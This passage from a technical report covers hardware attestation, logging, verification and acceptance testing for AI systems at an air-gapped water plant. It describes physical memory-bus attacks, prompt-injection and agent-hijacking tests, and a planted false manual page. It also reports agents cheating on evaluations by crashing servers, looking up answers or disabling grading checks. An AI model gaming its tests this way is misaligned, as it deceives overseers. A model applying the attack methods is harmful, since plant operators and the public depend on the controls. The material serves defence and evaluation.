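For processors, staff can carry the data across the air gap as files. The isolated machine writes a file that identifies it, a connected computer uses that file to download the certificates, and staff bring the certificates back to a local store. Intel documents this route for its processors. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes one for AMD's that keeps the revocation list on the computer doing the checking.

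Intel requires a machine to be registered again after someone adds or replaces a processor, and after some security updates, so a repair can require another trip to register it. A plant that keeps a spare processor can install it without outside help, but cannot attest the repaired machine until the registration is complete.

Intel's verification data expire 30 days after download. If the checking computer refuses expired data, attestation becomes the first of the plant's dependencies to lapse, and the 90-day target falls to 30 days. Intel lets operators configure its verification software to accept expired data, so the plant could accept data up to 120 days old and log a warning each time.

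The drawback is that if Intel revokes a key or finds a flaw in its firmware the day after the plant collects its data, the checking computer will go on treating the affected machine as trusted until the next quarterly refresh.

Old drivers can also cause false alarms. NVIDIA's diagnostics can repair an accelerator by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise this change, so a healthy accelerator fails attestation. The plant should respond to expired data with a warning. If a measurement changes, it should take the machine out of service until an engineer has explained the change.

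### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Some processors and accelerators offer confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Customers can use attestation to check that this protection is on. The main customers are organisations that run secret work on someone else's hardware.

In 2025 researchers defeated several of these designs with attacks named WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which placed a device between a server's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to a shortcut in the encryption. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn secrets by comparing the encrypted text. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and worked on Intel and AMD machines with the latest updates.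 The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from some of these machines and also used such keys to run AI workloads outside NVIDIA's protection.

AMD and Intel regard such attacks as outside what their products promise. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's earlier position but notes that an integrity mode on its newer server processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. Intel disclosed the limits of its encryption in 2021, but the objection is fair for customers who bought the feature because they did not trust whoever held the machine.

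A site that relies on encryption in place of custody should therefore assume that a technician left alone with the server could read its weights and prompts. The technician might also extract the attestation key and use it to forge reports. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix in 2026 as unrealistic and proposes verifying which organisation manages each machine, which in effect brings custody back.

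These findings change little for the water plant, which keeps its server in a sealed cabinet. Attestation can still reveal altered software if the attacker never reached the memory sockets. The server still needs updates, though, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software to extract a root attestation secret from one generation of AMD processors.

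Sites with several accelerators should also ask whether traffic between the accelerators is encrypted. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode leaves it unencrypted, and a reply in the company's forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose it.

### Matching the measures to the attacker

Few sites have the resources for every measure. The US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect the weights of leading AI models from theft and defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct routes of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The measures in the table are examples for a small isolated site and are much less extensive than RAND's.

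| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Locked room, individual passwords, regular updates |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Secure boot, registered drives, a record of every visit |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two-person access, seals, measured boot, logs copied elsewhere |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Air gap, attestation with a list of the site's own chips, inspection of deliveries |
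| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | Shielded rooms, intensive staff vetting, X-ray checks of hardware |

RAND's study covers only theft, not attempts to alter a model or stop it from working. It also notes that guarding copies of weights that anyone can download has no value. The water plant runs an open-weight model, so its main concern is alteration, and it should spend on seals, boot checks and logs before encrypting the weights. A weapons laboratory with a closed model has to prevent both theft and alteration.

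RAND appears not to have revised the 2024 study by early December 2026, but it has extended the approach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) defines five similar levels for protecting technical know-how and identifies 44 routes of attack. Someone can give away know-how in a short conversation, so the main defence it proposes is to limit how much each person knows.

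A separate non-profit group is turning the highest level into a standard for AI laboratories. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It requires an air gap, shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. For example, a link limited to 4,000 bytes a second could carry about 1,000 tokens of text each second, but stealing 140 GB of weights over it would take 405 days, even if the attacker had taken over every computer inside that area.

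### Inspecting chips, and what stays closed

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host computer cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid reports and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. For critical parts, the draft adds X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

Testing only a sample works poorly for small orders. If one of the plant's eight accelerators is counterfeit and engineers test two at random, they have a 25% chance of picking it. They should test all eight and the spares.

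Even a full inspection can miss a hidden function added at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a function could bypass every other security mechanism. Buying from several manufacturers spreads this risk but does not make any one chip easier to check.

Outsiders also cannot fully examine the firmware in leading AI chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls the lack of transparency a significant challenge for security researchers. The slides of a later investigation, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, report that NVIDIA's system encrypts the contents of some messages between the processor and the accelerator but not the data that organises their queues. They add that the proprietary components still make analysis difficult. Attestation can prove that an accelerator runs the firmware NVIDIA signed, but independent auditors do not have a complete account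 of what that firmware does.

Some of the parts around the accelerator have open designs. OpenTitan is a published design for a root-of-trust chip, and coreboot and OpenBMC are open firmware for starting and managing servers. Engineers can read all three and build the firmware themselves. They still have to trust the factory that makes the chips, and the accelerator's computing cores remain closed.

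Keeping the AI separate from the safety equipment limits the damage here too, as long as the chlorine monitor and its fallback do not run on accelerators.

### Hardware that enforces rules of use

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG for verifying how owners use their AI chips. It puts the accelerator and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-proof enclosure. All data to and from the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the work, such as "this model was trained with less than a stated amount of computation", without revealing the model. If someone opens the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can also destroy the accelerator.

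The guarantee processor can also block work that breaks a set of rules. Its owner might set the rules, or several governments might have to agree on them. Petrie and colleagues mainly have international agreements on AI in mind, but an operator could use the same hardware to ensure that a server runs only models the operator has signed.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device might require a firmware update, for example every three months, and stop the accelerator from working without one. Another option is a licence that expires. Either would build into the hardware an external dependency that the operator could not remove. An isolated plant should accept such a chip only if the plant itself sets the rules and the update interval.

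Operators cannot plan a system around FlexHEG today. It was a proposal in April 2025, and its designers listed several unsolved technical problems. Confidential computing already supplies some of the parts, including encryption and signed reports, but the tamper-proof enclosure is further off. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host processor for memory isolation and code checks.

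### What to log for one decision

An auditor who investigates a bad answer needs enough information to reconstruct it. For each answer from the language model, the plant should record:

- the time, the user and the question;
- the full prompt as the model received it, including the template and the retrieved passages;
- the hashes of the weights and of the inference program, with its settings;
- the temperature, the seed, and the type and number of accelerators;
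- the answer as token numbers, because different tokens can produce the same text;
- any tool calls, and whether software allowed them;
- what the operator saw, approved or rejected, and what the equipment then did.

The last item links the model's output to its effect. Without it, the plant could show that the assistant proposed a setpoint of 2.4, but not whether anybody used it.

Storing the logs is rarely a problem. A prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 300 take about 33 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, so 1,000 answers a month need about 33 megabytes. The sensor model reads 100 numbers every 30 seconds, or about 420 megabytes a year. The logs may contain secrets, so they need the same protection as the documents the model reads.

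### Making edits visible

An intruder who has altered a setting will often want to alter the log too. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The program calculates a value for each entry from the entry and the value before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

If an intruder changes entry 5,000 out of 10,000, the value for that entry no longer matches. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recalculate that value and the 5,000 that follow. A computer can do this in less than a second, so a chain stored only on the server gives little protection.

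The plant therefore has to keep a recent value somewhere the intruder cannot reach. It can send the latest value and the number of entries to head office every hour over its outward link, and write them in the paper custody record once a day. If the intruder then changes or deletes an older entry, the log no longer matches the stored values. The intruder can still rewrite entries that are less than an hour old.

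A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, or an answer that the program never logged. Engineers can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a separate count of network requests.

### Re-running answers to check the model

Re-running a logged request can show whether the stated model produced the answer. This must be done on a separate machine with a verified copy of the weights, because a tampered server would produce the same altered answer again. Plant staff can carry the log on a disc to the quarantine computer and re-run the request there.

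If both machines have the same accelerators and software and run in repeatable mode, their answers should match exactly, so any difference needs an explanation. Exact matching fails when the arithmetic varies slightly, for example because the plant had to move from eight accelerators to four.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check logged answers whose tokens were chosen at random. To choose each token, the program adds noise to every candidate's score and takes the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a checker who has the seed can recreate it. The checker runs the model on the logged prompt and answer together, calculates the totals at every position, and measures how far the logged token's total falls below the highest one.

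Suppose the checker's best token is "open", with a total of 12.31, but the log contains "close". If "close" has a total of 12.30, the gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, but rounding is unlikely to explain the gap if the total is 9.10. Most tokens match and have a gap of zero, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, measuring detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It distinguished 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Storing the attention cache in 8 bits changes the output less and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 only when the honest runs came from matching accelerators.

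A second version saves compressed copies of the model's internal values as it runs. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. However, it cannot show that the model chose the tokens properly, because someone could write a false answer, run it through the correct model and save values that match.

Other methods check requests individually. *IMMACULATE* (2026) detected more than 40% of requests answered by a different model and at least 1.3% of those answered by a quantised one, with fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 honest requests. The false-alarm rate is extrapolated from experiments on only thousands of requests. Even at a 1.3% detection rate, checking 100 requests gives a 73% chance of catching a supplier that secretly uses a quantised model for every answer.

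*FlashProve-Next* (2026) tests ways to check the calculation itself. When a machine secretly used 8-bit weights, a check at the boundaries between layers exposed as little as 3% of the computation. Checking each matrix multiplication exposed 68%, and the strictest version exposed all of it. The test used six prompts and a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

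Customers who see only a hosted model's text have much weaker tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three such tests on three models, and for two of the models, none of the tests reliably detected the 8-bit version. Mathematical proofs of the whole calculation would show conclusively which model ran, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about nine days for a 300-token answer.

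### How many answers to check

Checking a sample can miss rare tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the formula for a related problem, checking parts of a quantised model file. If m of N items are false and a checker examines k at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 1,000 answers a month, ten of them false, checking 100 finds at least one 65% of the time. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. A sample is good at showing that the plant has been running the wrong model all month, and poor at finding the one answer somebody changed.

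The water plant has time to check every answer. The checker does not have to generate the answer again one token at a time, so it can process all 8,300 tokens at the faster speed for prompts. At 2,000 tokens a second, that takes about four seconds per answer, or 70 minutes for the month. A busy service would have to check a sample, which should always include answers that led to a change in equipment.

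When the arithmetic varies, the checker needs one threshold for the average gap over a day's answers, to detect a wrong model. It also needs a threshold that flags any single token with a very large gap, because one altered sentence hardly changes the daily average. If the daily threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the plant can expect three or four false alarms a year, few enough for an engineer to investigate each one.

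A match between the re-run and the log shows that the logged model gives the logged answer to the logged input. If an attacker lowered the chlorine reading before it reached the log, the re-run will reproduce the sensor model's mistake. The auditor should therefore also compare the logged readings with the hand measurements that staff take once a shift.

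## Testing the system before acceptance and running it afterwards

A sealed cabinet and a matching hash are good evidence that the plant runs the system it chose, but not that the system is good enough. To check that, the plant needs an acceptance test, a fixed set of tests that the system must pass before staff use it and again after each change. After acceptance, no supplier monitors the system from outside, so the plant's own staff have to notice and deal with faults.

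### Turning requirements into pass or fail tests

A testable requirement states what the engineers will do, what they will measure and which result counts as a failure. "The assistant must be reliable" is not testable, because two engineers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the assistant passed. The thresholds below are examples. A real plant would set its own based on its equipment and the harm each failure could cause.

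| Requirement | Test | Threshold | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor model flags high chlorine even if an attacker shifts readings by 0.4 | Two verification programs analyse the final weights | Both prove the property | Proof files, hash of the weights |
| A bad command cannot push chlorine above 4.0 milligrams per litre | Engineers force the pump to full speed on a test loop, at day and night flows | Peak below 4.0 in all 20 runs | Readings, switching times, flow settings |
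| The same prompt gives the same answer | Bit-by-bit comparison over 300 mixed batches | No difference | Outputs, software versions, accelerator types |
| An answer or the manual page appears within 30 seconds | 1,000 of the longest permitted requests under full load | None late | Timing log |
| Answers about safety-critical steps are correct | Two people grade answers to 300 new questions | No wrong answer, at most 60 declined | Questions, answers, both sets of grades |
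| Hostile text cannot operate equipment | Ten-day attack test | No forbidden tool call gets through | Every attempt and its result |
| The system runs alone for 90 days | Disconnection test | No unresolved dependency | Inventory, list of repairs |
| Staff can run the plant without the AI | Unannounced drill on each of five shifts | Takeover within three minutes | Times, chlorine readings |

The system has to pass every line of the acceptance test, because a good average score can hide a serious weakness. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) presents a framework for testing software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under this framework, a program with the higher overall score can still be rejected if it confuses payments with income too often. The framework also counts crashes, late answers and malformed output as results, so that testers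 cannot drop them, and it forbids relaxing a threshold after seeing the errors. If the plant's engineers find two wrong answers and then decide that two are acceptable, the threshold no longer limits errors.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

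(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in 300 trials therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. A claim of one in a thousand needs 3,000 clean trials (2,995 by the exact formula), and a claim of one in a million needs 3 million.

The plant's two graders together spend 20 minutes on each answer, so 300 answers take 100 hours, 3,000 take 1,000 hours, and 3 million would take a million hours. The plant can realistically claim a failure rate of about one in a hundred for the language model, or one in a thousand with great effort. Any stronger claim has to be based on the equipment around the model.

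A single failure increases the number of trials needed to support the claim. According to *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, testers who want 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 99% need 297 trials without a failure, 472 with one failure or 626 with two. The plant has to choose one of these plans beforehand, because engineers who keep adding trials until the results meet the target will eventually pass a bad system.

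The rule also holds only for independent trials. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which covers laser sensors on vehicles, applies it to frames or recorded sequences treated as independent draws. If the plant writes ten versions of each of 300 questions, it can run 3,000 trials. But a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others, so the trials may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, asking that question 3,000 times counts as only one trial.

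Testing several claims together lowers the confidence that all of them hold. If five claims each have a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does is up to 25%. To keep the total at 5%, the plant can allow 1% for each claim. The upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials then becomes 4.6/n, so showing a rate of at most one in a thousand takes 4,600 clean trials.

### Attack testing

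The 3/n rule assumes that daily use resembles the test, but an attacker deliberately makes it different. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. A test with 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 0.3% chance of including one, so the assistant will almost certainly pass. An attacker who finds such a prompt can hide it in a manual, and the assistant may then fail whenever an operator asks about that page.

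Testing with attacks instead of ordinary questions can still overstate a system's robustness. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an output filter let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. That many independent trials would put the success rate of similar attacks below 0.02%, but these trials were not independent because the attacker learned from each failure. The figure also cannot cover a method the attacker never tried. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the same objection to tests in general. Even if an attacker adapts well within the techniques it uses, a test that omits a technique can overstate robustness.

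An attack test therefore needs a written description of the attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say testers should define what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions. For example, in *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an AI system trained to attack other models, the attacker may replace one search result or alter a few unimportant files, but not privileged ones, and may query the target only a limited number of times. The water plant might specify the following.

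- Goals: a wrong restart step, a forbidden tool call, and ten other harmful results.
- Access: the testers may rewrite one page of one manual.
- Knowledge: they have the weights, the plant's instructions to the model and the search program.
- Budget: 400 attempts at each goal over ten working days, with help from a current AI model.
- Adaptation: they see the result of each attempt before making the next.

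Attacks adapted to a particular model can succeed far more often than standard ones. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, so these percentages don't show how vulnerable current models are, but a plant that had run only the standard attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

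CAISI found that repeated attempts raised the average attack success rate on five harmful tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The plant should record how many attempts each goal took and report the results for each goal separately, because an average can hide one serious weakness among many trivial ones.

Errors in grading can distort a low success rate. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and a grading program recognises 90% of those but also counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The program will report a success rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Staff should check every reported success and a sample of the reported failures, which may include successes the program missed.

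### When to stop attacking

If testers stop too early, their results may reflect only the size of their budget. In *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents solved about 8% of the hacking exercises only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some exercises took up to 50 million. In a separate AISI study, agents attacked a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

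AISI is working on a minimum budget for informative tests, based on whether more computing power still lets an agent solve harder tasks. The plant can adapt the idea by counting how many of its 12 goals the testers have reached after 100, 200 and 400 attempts at each. If the counts are 3, 5 and 5, the last doubling added nothing and the testers can stop. If they are 3, 5 and 8, the attack is still improving, and the plant should either extend the test or record the result as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

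Ordinary accuracy tests can stop once their estimates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method for doing this, which removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in one evaluation. An attack test should not use precision as its stopping rule, because it could end with a precise measurement of a weak attacker.

If a single forbidden tool call gets through, the test ends and the system fails. After the repair, the testers start again with the full budget because they need time to adapt to the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that even a passing result depends on who the testers are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has.

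### Five criteria for critical infrastructure

A defence that works in a laboratory may be useless in a plant that cannot stop for testing. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, proposes five criteria for judging whether a defence would work under such conditions.

- Detection-to-containment latency is the time from the first unsafe behaviour until staff or equipment have confirmed that it is under control. It includes the minutes an operator spends understanding an alarm and getting approval to act.
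- Explainability and interpretability mean that an operator can decide whether to trust, override or abandon a recommendation. An explanation has to name the source, the uncertainty and the available fallback.
- Adversarial robustness has to hold against attacks that combine several methods.
- Supply-chain risk mitigation covers the origin of every component, control over updates and quick removal of a suspect part.
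- Incident response has to cover the model, its prompts, its documents and its permissions as well as the computers.

Thapa and colleagues do not offer these criteria as a complete compliance framework, and they set no numerical limits. The plant's acceptance table already covers most of the list, but its tests check each defence separately, which falls short of the third criterion.

Estimating the combined strength of defences from separate tests can understate the risk. Suppose a filter stops 90% of hostile documents and the model resists 90% of the rest. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks succeed. If the filter is a version of the same model, text that gets past one may get past the other, and up to 10% could succeed. AISI describes a safety case that combines results from separate component tests, since testing everything at once is often impractical. That saves work, but the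 plant should still test the combinations an attacker would be most likely to choose.

One test could combine two attacks that the plant has handled separately. A tester lowers every chlorine reading by 0.4 and plants a false manual page stating that portable test kits read 0.4 too high after a power cut. On its own, the sensor attack would show up in the next hand measurement. But if the operator asks the assistant about the difference, it may use the false page to give a reason to ignore it. The plant passes only if its procedure makes the operator treat the disagreement as a fault, whatever the assistant answers.

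### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a result or document that supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough.

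The plant might claim that hostile text cannot make the assistant change the chlorine setpoint. The argument is that the assistant can call only two read-only tools and that separate software blocks every other call. The evidence is the permission file, the code that enforces it and the attack test record. If the argument is sound, the claim holds for any text. A claim that the assistant gives correct restart steps is weaker because it is based on a sample of questions, so it should include the measured bound, such as "wrong in fewer than 1% of questions like those tested".

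Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between limits that engineers impose from outside the model and limits within it, such as trained refusals. Adapted attacks often defeat a model's own resistance, so the plant should not base any safety-critical claim on a refusal alone.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases compare a system with an older one without stating how safe the older one was or what difference would be acceptable. Many also omit how recent, independent or reproducible the evidence is. At most 10% connect their claims to monitoring during operation. To avoid this last gap, the plant can record beside each claim which measurement would disprove it and who must act on that measurement.

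One worked example is a government pilot in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replaced one of two people who scored bids for contracts. Nobody could define the correct score, so the claim was that a person and the AI together were no worse than two people. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, and the limit was 5%.

This case is clearly structured, but little evidence supports it. If 2.8% is the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed, they disagreed on five or six bids, and the true share could be slightly above 5% at 95% confidence. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong score. Because the bids were synthetic, the result does not cover a bidder who hides instructions to the AI in a document.

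### How an approving body decides

The person who approves a system should not be the one who built it. On US defence networks, the designated official can authorise a system, authorise it with conditions, allow only a test period or refuse. The decision applies to a stated use, so an official may approve a model for searching manuals and refuse it for anything that affects a pump.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written for developers who want to prevent misuse of their models, sets out a sequence that an approver can follow. The developer states the requirements and the attackers considered, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, and plans regular reassessment. The decision on whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient comes only after these steps. AISI recommends that third parties gather or review the evidence, which matters at a small plant where everyone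 knows the engineer whose project is under review.

No decision to accept an AI system on a classified network appears to be public, but there is a documented acceptance decision in medicine. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. The agency reviewed a study of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The program detected 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 89.5% of the others.

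The agency accepted a program that missed about one case in eight. It limited the approved use, excluding, among others, people who had already had laser treatment. The program's negative results came with an instruction to return in 12 months, so a missed case could be caught then. The study did not test the program under attack, so a defence accreditor would need the attack test as well.

The water plant's approver could allow the sensor model to raise alarms automatically, because it has proofs and an independent fallback, but allow the assistant to answer questions only if the manual page appears beside the answer. The written approval should list these conditions, the files it covers and the date it expires.

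### How acceptance goes wrong

A system can pass a test because it was trained or adjusted on the same questions. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, after finding signs that every model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* concludes that higher scores increasingly reflected this exposure. The same thing happens on a small scale if the plant sends its 400 questions to a supplier, or if engineers correct the failed answers and run the same questions again. The plant should keep a sealed set of questions that nobody uses during development, and replace it after each use.

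Agents can also exploit faults in the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's records for such cases. In at least 4.8% of the records from an internal set of hacking tasks, agents passed by cheating, crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In other tests, agents looked up answers online or disabled the checks that graded them. Someone at the plant should therefore read a sample of the passed tests as well as the failed ones.

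The test machine may differ from the one in the control room. A supplier might demonstrate the 16-bit model on eight accelerators but deliver the 4-bit version on four, which changes the answers and the response time. The plant should run the final test on the installed machine, or on an exact duplicate if the test could cause damage, with the real manuals and the full number of users.

If the certificate names only "the plant assistant", it seems to cover every later update, even though only one version was approved. The approval should list the hashes of the weights, the inference program, the instructions and the permission file, and lapse when any of them changes. It should also expire on a set date even if nothing changes, because attackers get better models. A reasonable minimum is an annual attack test by an attacker using current models.

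### Watching for drift without the supplier

Drift is a gradual change that makes a model less suitable for its job, and CISA and its partners list it among the risks of AI in operational technology. The weights of the plant's models stay the same, but pumps wear, river water changes with the seasons, and operators start to ask about equipment that the manuals do not cover. The isolated plant can look for such changes only in its own records, whereas a hosted supplier might notice them across many customers.

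Hand measurements can reveal drift in the chlorine analyser. Suppose the difference between a hand measurement and the analyser's reading normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 milligrams per litre. Staff take three measurements a day, so after ten days the average of 30 differences has a standard error of 0.1/√30, or about 0.018. A lasting shift of 0.05 would be 2.7 standard errors, enough to justify recalibration, although no single measurement would have revealed it.

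Engineers can track how often the assistant declines to answer. If it normally declines 10% of 1,000 questions a month, chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than two points. A month at 14% probably means something has changed, such as a new pump whose manual nobody has added. Engineers can also rerun the fixed questions from the acceptance test each month. A repeatable model should give identical answers every time, so any difference points to a changed file or a hardware fault.

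Limits that trigger the fallback need a similar calculation. Under its earlier rule, the plant withdraws a model after two wrong answers in a monthly set of 50 questions. If the true error rate is 1%, this happens by chance in 9% of months, or about once a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, the rule has a 72% chance of detecting the increase each month. This is a sensible compromise as long as the engineers write new questions every month, because a repeatable model would give the same answers to the old ones.

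### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good attack detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector examines a set of readings from the plant every 30 seconds, or about 1,051,000 sets a year. It flags 99% of the sets altered by an attacker and wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal ones. If one ten-minute attack a year alters 20 sets, the detector will raise about 20 correct alarms and 1,050 false ones each year.

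| | Sets of readings | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the attacker | 20 | 20 |
| Normal | 1,051,000 | 1,051 |

Only 20 of the 1,071 alarms are real, so the chance that a given alarm means an attack is about 2%. In general the chance is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of altered readings, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising t from 99% to 100% would barely change the result, because almost all the alarms come from f.

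The plant would have about three false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they would take 175 hours a year, and operators would soon learn to dismiss them. If every alarm also triggered the fallback, it would replace the AI three times a day unnecessarily.

The plant could greatly reduce false alarms by requiring a second detector to agree, such as one that compares the readings with the dose calculated from pump speed and flow. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one a year, while the pair still catches 98% of altered readings. However, an attacker then has to fool only one of the two detectors to stay hidden. The plant can send single alarms to a list that an engineer reviews each morning, and wake somebody only when both detectors agree. Alarms at hard limits, such as the chlorine threshold of 2.8, should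 always trigger an immediate response.

### Drills, incidents and staff

Monthly shifts without the AI maintain manual skills, but staff who know the date can prepare for it. Some drills should start without warning, at night or during a pump fault, and include tasks that the AI usually does. If an operator takes 12 minutes to find the restart procedure in the printed manual, the manual needs a better index. Staff should also practise deciding to switch the AI off, since an operator who fears blame may wait too long.

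CISA and its partners advise operators to include AI in their incident response plans. An isolated plant has to write its plan assuming that nobody outside can log in and help.

1. The operator on duty switches the pump to the fallback and the assistant off, without asking permission.
2. Staff measure the chlorine by hand at several points. If the water may be unsafe, they call the health authority before they investigate the computers.
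3. An engineer copies the logs, model files and documents to write-once discs before restarting anything, and a second person signs the custody record.
4. The engineer compares the hashes with the approved ones and re-runs the suspect answers on the quarantine computer. If the model files match, the cause is more likely to be a document, a sensor or a person.
5. Staff search the log for every other answer that used the same page or file, and warn the operators who received them.
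6. The plant restores a known good version, repeats the acceptance test and gets a new approval.
7. Staff tell the supplier and other plants what happened, by telephone or on a disc, after removing anything confidential.

The first step takes seconds, but the last three may take weeks, so the plant's reduced mode has to last that long.

The plant may not have the staff for this work. Quarterly revalidation takes about 1,070 hours a year, false alarms take 175, and the monthly sets of 50 questions take another 200. The total of 1,445 hours is most of one full-time job, and it excludes retraining models, carrying in updates and running drills. The plant needs at least two engineers who can do all of it, because one will sometimes be ill or on holiday.

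Keeping an engineer on site at all hours would take five or six people, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700. A small plant is unlikely to hire that many, but it can train every operator to carry out the first two steps and keep an engineer on call for the rest. If it cannot staff even that, it should give up the assistant and keep the sensor model, which needs far less testing.
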